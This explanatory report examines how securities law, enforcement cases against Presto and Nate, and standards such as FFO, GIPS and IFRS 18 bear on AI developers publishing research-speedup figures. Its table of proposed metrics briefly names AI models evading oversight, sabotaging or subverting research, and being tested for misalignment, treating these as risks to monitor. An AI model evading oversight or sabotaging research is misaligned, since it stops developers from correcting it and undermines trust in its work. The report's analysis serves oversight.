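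A company can partly avoid the guidance by giving a metric outside its MD&A, such as in the description of its business or on an earnings call. SEC staff sometimes object. In an exchange quoted on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, they pointed out that a company discussed subscriber numbers on its earnings calls. They asked it to include these numbers in its MD&A, with figures for earlier periods, if it used them to manage the business, or to explain why it didn't need to. The company agreed to add them. The staff could ask the same of Alphabet, whose chief executive has told investors what share of Google's code is generated by AI. But Alphabet could reply that it doesn't use that number to run the business, which may well be true.

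Mayer Brown's *SEC Issues MD&A Guidance* (2020) describes the guidance as the Commission's own interpretation of existing MD&A requirements. That interpretation carries more weight than the staff's answers about non-GAAP measures, which are only the staff's views, but it isn't a rule and creates no new duty. The SEC can't penalize a company just for ignoring the guidance. It would have to show that the company broke the underlying MD&A rule or misled investors.

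KPMG notes that the guidance also reminds companies to maintain effective disclosure controls, the procedures that ensure their filings are complete and accurate. Listed companies must have these controls, so someone at Anthropic should now be checking code share before it goes into an annual report, although nobody outside the company has to check it.

### When is a misleading figure illegal?

A misleading statement is generally illegal only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Three provisions matter most for a figure like code share.

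| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 17(a)(2) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which statements? | Any made in connection with buying or selling shares | Any used to obtain money in an offer or sale of shares | Those in a registration statement |
| Private companies? | Yes | Yes | Only if they register shares for sale |
| What fault? | Intent or recklessness | Negligence | None, for the company itself |
| Who can bring a case? | Government and investors | Government | Investors who bought the registered shares |

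Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule, applies to a blog post or a pitch to a venture capitalist as well as to an official filing. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘AI-Washing’* advises public companies to expect scrutiny of their AI claims in press releases, social media posts and marketing materials.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is much stricter, but it covers only the registration statement. A company is liable even for an honest mistake there, and investors generally don't have to prove that they read the statement. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, so they have a strong reason to ask for the evidence behind each number.

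Anthropic was still a private company when it published its code share on its website in June 2026. An investor suing over that figure would have had to show that Anthropic knew it was wrong or was reckless about it, and that the investor had relied on it. An investor suing over the figure in the S-1 would not have to show knowledge, recklessness or reliance.

This liability now applies to Anthropic. The SEC declared the company's registration statement effective on November 18, 2026, and the shares began trading the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed, with buyers paying $83 each for 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion in total. The declaration doesn't mean that the SEC checked the numbers. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

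A court would judge the figures as of November 18. If a material figure was false and caused the shares to fall $10 below the offering price, the damages would be about $11.3 billion (1.127 billion shares × $10), assuming every buyer had a claim. Anthropic could reduce the damages by showing that part of the fall had another cause.

Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement. Those shares weren't registered, so Section 11 doesn't cover them. The buyers paid the same price as the public but would have to rely on the fraud rules or their contracts.

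Listing also increases the legal risk of statements on the company's website. Courts usually presume that investors in a heavily traded stock relied on public information because the stock's price reflects it. Since November 19, a false code-share figure in a blog post could therefore support a class action by investors who never saw the post, if they could also prove intent or recklessness.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, investors would care about code share, because how much of the work AI already does is close to the center of the investment case. It would still be hard to persuade a court that the difference between 88 and 92 percent mattered to them, but easier if a company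 claimed 90 percent when the true share was 40.

Estimates are harder to challenge than counts. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honestly held opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. This rule would probably give some protection to a staff estimate of a fourfold speedup, or to a statement that Anthropic has met its acceleration threshold based on what it expects from future models. However, the special legal protection for listed companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings.

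### Presto's automated orders

The SEC has already brought a case over a self-reported automation rate. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) covers what the company told investors between November 2021 and May 2023.

Presto reported that its system had "non-intervention" rates above 95 percent, and "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 percent at its largest customer's restaurants. These rates measured how often the restaurant's own staff didn't have to step in, but investors naturally thought that software was handling nearly every order alone.

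Until September 2022, every unit in use ran on another company's technology. Presto then introduced its own, which turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order by hand. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70 percent of orders.

| Measure for Presto's own technology | Rate |
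|---|---|
| Orders without restaurant staff intervening, as reported in January 2023 | Over 95% |
| The same measure across all locations, as disclosed in December 2023 | 85% on average |
| Orders without any person intervening, original version | 0% |
| Orders without any person entering them, version tested from June 2023 | About 30% |

So Presto's measure was real but had a misleading name, and the company also quoted a rate that only some locations achieved. Its executives knew the name was a problem. In January 2023, one wrote that the company was reporting over 95 percent accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained the measure only after learning that the SEC was investigating.

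The SEC also found that for more than two years Presto had no established process for reviewing its periodic reports, and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. To show that the claims were material, the SEC cited an analyst who took the rates to mean that no humans intervened.

The case ended with the order of January 14, 2025, in which Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, and said it had considered Presto's finances and cooperation. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares in August 2024. Presto also defaulted on a loan, and an investor group including Remus Capital bought the business, according to Restaurant Technology News' *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (2025). As of January 2025, the business was still selling drive-through voice systems under the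 name Presto Phoenix.

A developer could make the same mistake when reporting the share of its code written by AI. If it reported that AI wrote 95 percent of its code "without engineer intervention", but contractors rewrote much of that code before anyone merged it, the number could be correct and still badly mislead readers.

### Nate's automated purchases

Nate was a private company with a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any online store. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil complaint. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the SEC alleges that he claimed automation rates above 90 percent when the true rate was "essentially zero". The Justice Department put the actual rate at "effectively zero percent".

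Presto's rate at least measured something, whereas Nate's was invented, if the allegations are true. Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists, but its AI never completed purchases consistently. The Justice Department alleges that Saniger told employees to keep the real automation rate secret. The SEC also alleges that he had engineers stand by during product demonstrations to complete the test purchases themselves. A demonstration can be faked in this way, so it is a poor substitute for an audit.

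The alleged fraud took place over two private funding rounds between 2019 and 2022. Nate had no listed shares and no registration statement, so the case depends on rules that cover private companies. No plea or verdict appears to have become public by early December 2026.

In both cases the real rate was close to zero, so nobody had to argue about definitions to see the problem. Government investigators could also find out who had entered the orders or completed the purchases. But if a developer claimed that AI wrote 90 percent of its code and the true share was 75, investigators would have to decide who wrote a function that Claude drafted and an engineer half rewrote.

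### False numbers and flattering ones

Nothing suggests that Anthropic's code figures resemble Nate's. The concern is that a correct figure can make research look faster than it is, and securities law offers much less protection against that.

| What a developer might publish | Likely legal position, if investors would care |
|---|---|
| A code share of 95% when its own records show 60% | Illegal |
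| 95% "written by AI", without saying that it counts everything from sessions where AI helped | Probably illegal, since the name misleads, as at Presto |
| 95%, clearly defined, with no mention that research is barely faster | Usually legal |
| Lines of code instead of pull requests, because lines grew more | Usually legal, but the guidance asks for an explanation if the measure was already in the MD&A |

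Securities law prohibits half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 about false and misleading statements by staying silent. Investors have to identify a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. Trump Hotels told a half-truth when it reported its profit "before" a one-time charge, although every number was correct. Twitter's shareholders sued on the same theory.

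A developer would therefore take a bigger legal risk if it presented its code share as proof that research was going ten times as fast when its own estimate was 1.5 times. It could avoid most of that risk, and also serve its readers, by including a warning like the one Anthropic attached to its eightfold figure.

A registration statement must meet a higher standard, because Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require a company to disclose. Those rules require the MD&A to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect the business. A company whose research was speeding up enough to change its costs or risks might therefore have to tell investors, even if it had never published a speedup figure. This may be one reason Anthropic warned investors in early November that it could soon meet its acceleration threshold.

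Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so it does little for other readers of speedup figures. If a developer understated its pace of progress in a risk report, a safety evaluator who relied on the figure would have no claim. The SEC could act only if the statement was connected with buying or selling shares and the error would have mattered to investors.

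## What turns a company's own measure into a common standard, and could it happen for AI research?

Securities law lets AI developers measure their research however they like, as long as they don't mislead investors. But readers can compare two developers only if both use the same definition. Companies in other industries have sometimes agreed on one. Property companies settled on a common profit measure in 1991, and investment managers adopted shared rules for reporting their returns. An international accounting standard will also soon govern the way many companies present adjusted profit.

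### Funds from operations

A real estate investment trust (REIT) is a company that owns property, such as apartments or shopping centers, and pays most of its income to shareholders. Under GAAP, it must deduct depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads the original cost of a building over its expected life. This suits a delivery van, which wears out, but a well-kept building may be worth more after 20 years than it cost. Net income can therefore make a healthy trust look unprofitable.

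In 1991 the trusts' trade association, Nareit, created a measure called funds from operations (FFO) after consulting accounting firms, its own members and people who use the trusts' accounts. Nareit (2018) defines FFO as GAAP net income excluding depreciation and amortization of real estate, gains and losses on selling certain property, gains and losses from a change in control, and write-downs of certain property.

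Suppose a trust has net income of $20 million. To calculate this, it deducted $50 million of depreciation on buildings and $2 million on computers and furniture, and included a $15 million gain from selling a building.

FFO = 20 + 50 − 15 = $55 million

The $2 million remains a cost, because computers wear out at a property company as they do anywhere else. The original definition had trusts add back depreciation and amortization without specifying which kinds, and they ended up adding back very different items. Nareit clarified the definition in 1995, 1999 and 2002, and combined its guidance into one document in 2018. The 1999 clarification established that FFO includes non-recurring events, so a trust can't remove the cost of a lawsuit just by calling it a one-off.

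The SEC's staff have accepted Nareit's definition of funds from operations and let trusts report the measure per share. A trust that modifies the definition has to meet the ordinary restrictions on non-GAAP measures, according to Deloitte's *4.12 Presentation of Funds From Operations*. This makes the standard version easier to publish.

Many trusts still publish an adjusted version, because FFO doesn't measure cash and investors often want to know how large a dividend a trust can afford. If the trust above spends $10 million a year on roofs and elevators, one analyst might deduct all of it and get $45 million, while another might deduct only the $6 million that seems routine and get $49 million. Nareit concluded that there was too little agreement for a single definition of adjusted FFO. It asks trusts to reconcile their own versions to both standard FFO and GAAP.

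### Investment managers' returns

The return on one investment account is fairly easy to calculate, but a manager with many accounts could choose which one to show. Suppose a manager runs five accounts of equal size with the same strategy, and they return 12, 8, 7, 3 and −2 percent. The average is 5.6 percent. A manager who leaves out the losing account, perhaps because that client has left, can report 7.5 percent, and one who presents the best account as typical can report 12 percent. CFA Institute's *Introduction to the GIPS® Standards* (2021) lists both practices, along with picking a flattering period, among those that once misled clients.

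By 1987 the misuse of such figures had led the SEC to consider regulating them. The Financial Analysts Federation, a predecessor of CFA Institute, wrote its own guidelines instead of waiting for the SEC. Those guidelines developed into the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), first published in 1999.

CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) requires a manager to place every fee-paying account over which it has discretion in at least one "composite", a group of accounts with a similar strategy. The manager must report the composite's average return, weighted by account size. It must start with at least five years of results, or the strategy's full history if that is shorter, and add another year annually until it shows at least ten. An AI developer under a similar rule couldn't publish the speedup of its fastest team and leave out the rest.

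GIPS is voluntary, but CFA Institute's *GIPS Compliance by the Numbers* (2024) reports that all of the world's 25 largest asset managers, and 85 of the top 100, claim to follow it for at least some of their assets. They do so largely because clients ask. In a CFA Institute survey, 68 percent of asset owners, such as pension funds, said they require or ask about compliance when they hire someone to manage shares and bonds. Only 41 percent said they do so for private equity, real estate and other assets that are hard to sell. Sean Gilligan, a compliance consultant, told GARP, an association of risk managers, that managers of alternative assets avoid GIPS when nobody requires it, and that their clients don't seem to want to require it.

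The rules also have to suit the business. Only a quarter of firms that run an institution's whole portfolio claimed compliance with GIPS in September 2023, according to Chief Investment Officer's *As OCIO Assets Grow, GIPS Standards Aim to Bring Consistency*. CFA Institute wrote separate guidance for these firms in 2024.

GIPS is weakest on verification, because a manager can claim compliance without hiring an independent verifier. If the manager does hire one, the verifier tests the manager's policies and procedures but gives no assurance about any particular return unless the manager pays for a further examination.

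### The accounting boards

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies in most countries outside the United States follow. In April 2024 it issued IFRS 18, which companies must apply to reporting periods starting in January 2027 or later. Investors had told the board that they found adjusted profit figures useful but couldn't always see how companies calculated them, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024).

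ESMA's *Reshaping performance* (2026), a statement by the European Union's securities regulator, describes the new duties for "management-defined performance measures", which are subtotals of income and expenses that a company uses publicly to present management's view of its overall performance. The company must list these measures in a single note to its financial statements, explain why it uses each one and how it calculates it, and provide a reconciliation that includes the tax effect of every item. It must also disclose any change to a measure. Regulation G already requires much of this, but auditors will now have to examine the measures because the notes are part of the financial statements.

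IFRS 18 still lets each company define its own adjusted profit, but the company must state in a note that the measure isn't necessarily comparable with similarly named measures at other companies. The standard does make operating profit more uniform. Companies used to decide for themselves what to include in it, and some counted their share of the profits of companies they partly owned. IFRS 18 moves that income to a separate investing category, so adjusted profits will have a more uniform starting point.

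IFRS 18 doesn't cover operating metrics such as user counts, because they aren't subtotals of income and expenses. BDO's *IFRS 18 requires detailed disclosure about management-defined performance measures* points out that adjusted cash flow isn't one either. The standard also excludes figures that a company gives only in social media posts or spoken remarks, which would matter for AI developers, whose executives often give figures this way.

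The US standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), considered going further and decided against it. FASB's *Financial KPIs for Business Entities* (2025) sets out the two options it put to the public in November 2024. FASB could define a few popular measures itself, such as EBITDA, or bring companies' own measures into the notes, as IFRS 18 does. Its staff had sampled companies that reported EBITDA and found that the companies didn't agree on what counted as earnings, interest, depreciation or amortization.

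Most respondents accepted that the measures weren't comparable, but more respondents doubted that common definitions would help than thought they would. Many also opposed moving companies' own measures into the notes, because they thought auditing would be difficult and companies might publish less. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Board Skeptical It Should Rein in Unofficial Metrics* (2025) quotes board member Marsha Hunt asking, "What is the problem we're trying to fix?" On June 24, 2026, the board declined to take on the project and removed it from its research agenda, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 24 Meeting* (2026).

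A different decision wouldn't have helped with AI speedup figures, because FASB had limited the project to measures that come from accounting records, leaving out customer churn, subscriber numbers and same-store sales. So retailers can still decide how many months a store must be open before it counts towards same-store growth.

### Which conditions matter?

These cases suggest five conditions for a common standard.

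| Condition | FFO | GIPS | Same-store sales | AI speedup figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed purpose | Yes, but not for judging dividends | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparable businesses | Yes | Yes, within a strategy | Partly | Partly |
| Users who can insist | Investors | Clients | Investors, but they haven't | Few so far |
| Body with authority | Nareit, backed by the SEC | CFA Institute | None | None |
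| Records that someone can check | Audited accounts | Account records | Sales records | For code and computing power, but not for judgments |

Three or four cases can't prove that all five conditions are necessary, and deciding whether a case meets a condition takes some judgment. But same-store sales are a useful comparison because they seem easy to standardize. Every retailer knows when each store opened and what it sold, and investors all want to know whether sales at existing stores are growing. The measure lacked an organization that would decide whether a store counts after 12 months or 18 and get retailers to follow.

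IFRS 18 isn't in the table because it standardizes disclosure and leaves the definitions to companies. Standardizing disclosure is easier than standardizing definitions, since companies don't need to have similar businesses or agree on what to measure, but it requires a body that can compel them to disclose.

The threat of regulation also seems to help. Investment managers acted when the SEC was about to, which let them write rules they could accept.

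### Does AI research meet them?

AI developers don't agree on the purpose of these figures. Their safety policies all treat automated research as a danger sign but, as Chan and colleagues show, define it differently. Anthropic's threshold is about the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that, compared with 2024, helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could significantly accelerate AI development. A developer could cross OpenAI's threshold long before Anthropic's, because better assistants needn't double the pace of progress. Investors, by contrast, mostly want to know whether research is getting cheaper or more productive.

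The businesses are only partly comparable. Alphabet reported in early 2026 that AI was generating half of Google's new code, well below Anthropic's later share of over 80 percent. But Google also maintains search, maps and a phone operating system, and old, complicated code may be harder to hand over to AI. To address a similar problem, GIPS requires each firm to define the part of the business its figures cover. AI developers could similarly report on their research organizations alone, as OpenAI already does for agent time.

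The biggest obstacle may be that few users can insist on a standard. A pension fund asks about GIPS because it is buying the manager's skill, and past returns are its main evidence. A company that subscribes to Claude is buying a model, which it can test without knowing how fast Anthropic's research is going. Safety evaluators do care about that speed, but they see internal data only when a developer lets them. Investors in Anthropic have been better placed to insist since its shares began trading in November, though they may be satisfied with revenue.

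No developer has much reason to be the first to share such data. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this a collective action problem because a developer that shares alone may help its competitors, attract regulators or damage its reputation. They want developers to adopt standardized internal monitoring now, in formats that would allow sharing later, and suggest voluntary commitments or government-arranged agreements as ways to start. The analysis, from the research organization RAND, is mostly the work of language models under human direction, but the argument is familiar from other industries.

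Epoch AI is the closest to a standard-setter. Anthropic adopted its scale for rating automation, and OpenAI used its list of research tasks. But Epoch AI can't require anyone to use them, or stop a developer from altering them.

AI research does better on records. Developers have complete histories of who changed which code, and they track computing power closely because it is expensive. Recording what AI wrote is harder when a person and a model work on the same function, but Chan and colleagues mention a proposed standard from Cursor, a maker of coding tools, for labeling AI-generated code. However, logs cannot show whether Claude "led" a project.

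### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues published the fullest proposal, a set of 14 metrics, in March 2026. They rated how feasible each one is and how sensitive the data would be.

| Metric | What it would show | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI could do the work | High | Low |
| 2. AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still add value | Moderate | Low to moderate |
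| 3. Staged attempts to evade oversight | How often the company would catch sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | How much oversight the models need | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Computing power needed for a given score | Pace of progress | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster people feel | High | Low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Who is steering the research | Low to moderate | High |
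| 8. How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI's output | Whether review is keeping up | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether oversight needs are growing | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of performance | Whether AI is replacing or separating them | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
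| 12. How the company divides its computing power | Whether agents are using more of it | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | High | Moderate |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | How much the company trusts it | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Neither code share nor output per engineer is on the list. Code appears only in supporting roles, such as one possible way to compare individual researchers' performance. Ten of the 14 metrics at least partly concern oversight, for which developers seldom publish numbers when they announce faster research.

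Computing's share of research spending is the metric closest to ordinary accounting:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 67 percent. If spending on computing rises to $8 billion the next year while the rest stays the same, the share rises to 80 percent. The developer may have used AI agents instead of hiring people, or it may just have trained a larger model. Metric 12 would help distinguish these explanations, because agents would increase the computing power used to run models internally, whereas a large training run wouldn't.

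Many of the metrics share the weakness of measuring automation that has already happened. They could also miss the most important change. If AI does everything except choose the research direction, progress may still be held up until people make that choice. Automating it could speed up research dramatically, but the measured share of automated work would barely rise.

METR made a much simpler suggestion, that Anthropic should have written "roughly two" instead of "less than two". Most readers would probably find an estimate with a range more useful than 14 separate series.

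Governments have begun to require some disclosure about AI development. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. That clause doesn't name a speedup metric. Chan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power, which is an input to research and doesn't show what AI contributed. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

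### A Regulation G for speedup figures

A rule modeled on Regulation G wouldn't tell developers which figure to publish. It would apply whenever they published one, and could require three things:

1. A fixed definition, including which code and which teams count, who or what does the rating, whether the average is a mean or a median, and the baseline period.
2. Restated past figures whenever the definition changes.
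3. An estimate of the pace of progress beside any figure for code, with a range and the name of whoever made the estimate.

Suppose an AI developer called Alder has been reporting production code per engineer as a multiple of its 2024 level. In the third quarter it starts counting experimental code too.

| Alder's figures | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, old definition | 5 times | 8 times | 12 times |
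| Code per engineer, new definition | 9 times | 17 times | 30 times |
| Pace of progress over the past year | 1.2–1.8 times | 1.3–2.0 times | 1.4–2.3 times |

Output grew that quarter by 50 percent on the old definition and 76 percent on the new one. Without the restated figures, readers would see 8 times followed by 30 times and conclude that it had nearly quadrupled. The bottom row would also keep readers from assuming that research was going 30 times as fast.

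A rule from GIPS would also be worth borrowing. Once Alder started publishing a figure, it would have to add new periods on a fixed schedule or explain why it had stopped. Otherwise it could publish only in good quarters.

### Why this isn't a reconciliation

Alder's table lists two quantities side by side but gives no way to calculate one from the other. Tarn's reconciliation worked because every line was a dollar amount from the company's books, and the lines added up.

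One could try to build something similar for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code by combining estimates from METR's staff with Ryan Greenblatt's model of research. Eight times as much code would become 4.4 times as much useful code, then 2.1 times as much research per person, and then progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Each step in this chain is an assumption, even though the chain looks like a reconciliation. Someone who thinks all the extra lines are useful would get about 1.8 times instead of 1.5. Tarn's accountants can look up what it cost to close the office, but Anthropic has no record of the value of a line of code.

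A true reconciliation would need an agreed base figure, like the GAAP net income to which FFO is reconciled. Metric 5, the computing power needed to reach a given score, is one candidate. A developer that needed half as much computing power as last year to get the same score on the same test would have become twice as efficient. Outsiders could run the test and keep its questions private.

Even this figure would require AI developers to agree on a test, a score and a scale. The figure can depend on the size of the models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of two model designs in which the better one was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale with 30 times the computing power. The figure also doesn't measure how good the best model is, because reaching a score of 50 percent can take less computing power every year while the top score stays at 75 percent.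 The IASB faced a similar but easier problem when it defined operating profit before asking companies to reconcile their own measures to it.

### Stale metrics, gaming and secrets

The best objection to a fixed metric is that it would soon be useless. Anthropic's code share went from low single digits before February 2025 to over 90 percent in September 2026, so it was informative for less than two years. Sarma and colleagues also report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release. FASB first discussed feedback on financial KPIs in December 2021 and decided only in June 2026 to take no action. A process that slow would produce standards for AI systems that were no longer in use.

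FFO and GIPS have lasted because their sponsors revised them, but those sponsors had years between revisions. AI developers may not have that long, so it would make more sense to standardize the procedure for changing a metric than the metric itself. A developer could replace a measure at any time if it published the old and new versions together for several quarters. This would take little extra work, since the developer already has the data.

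Gaming is a serious problem for any measure that affects pay, share prices or regulation. Engineers could pad their code, and a developer could train its models on material that resembles the test. The Alder table offers some protection against padding, because extra lines would raise the first two rows but not the third. Private tests would help with the second problem. Neither safeguard protects against a developer that wants a low figure, which Chan and colleagues consider a real possibility if companies fear government intervention. They suggest having third parties corroborate the results or collect the data.

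A developer could also avoid the rule by publishing nothing. Some companies stopped reporting adjusted earnings after Regulation G, and FASB's respondents worried about the same effect. Losing a useful estimate of the pace of progress would matter much more than losing a flattering code share. A government that needs the estimate for safety reasons would therefore have to require it from every large developer, including those that publish no speedup figures.

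The concern about secrets is strongest for details such as how a company divides its computing power, which could reveal its research strategy. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show how cautious a developer can be about explaining its progress. But a definition of "merged code" reveals very little to competitors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how fast their models are improving.

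For the more sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report confidentially to governments, which could publish industry averages. With so few leading developers, each could use the average to learn about its competitors' figures. Suppose three developers report, the published average speedup is 2.0, and one developer's own figure is 1.4. It can work out that its two competitors average 2.3, since (3 × 2.0 − 1.4) ÷ 2 = 2.3. A government could make this harder by publishing a range or waiting six months to publish, but a delay would also make the figure less useful as a warning.
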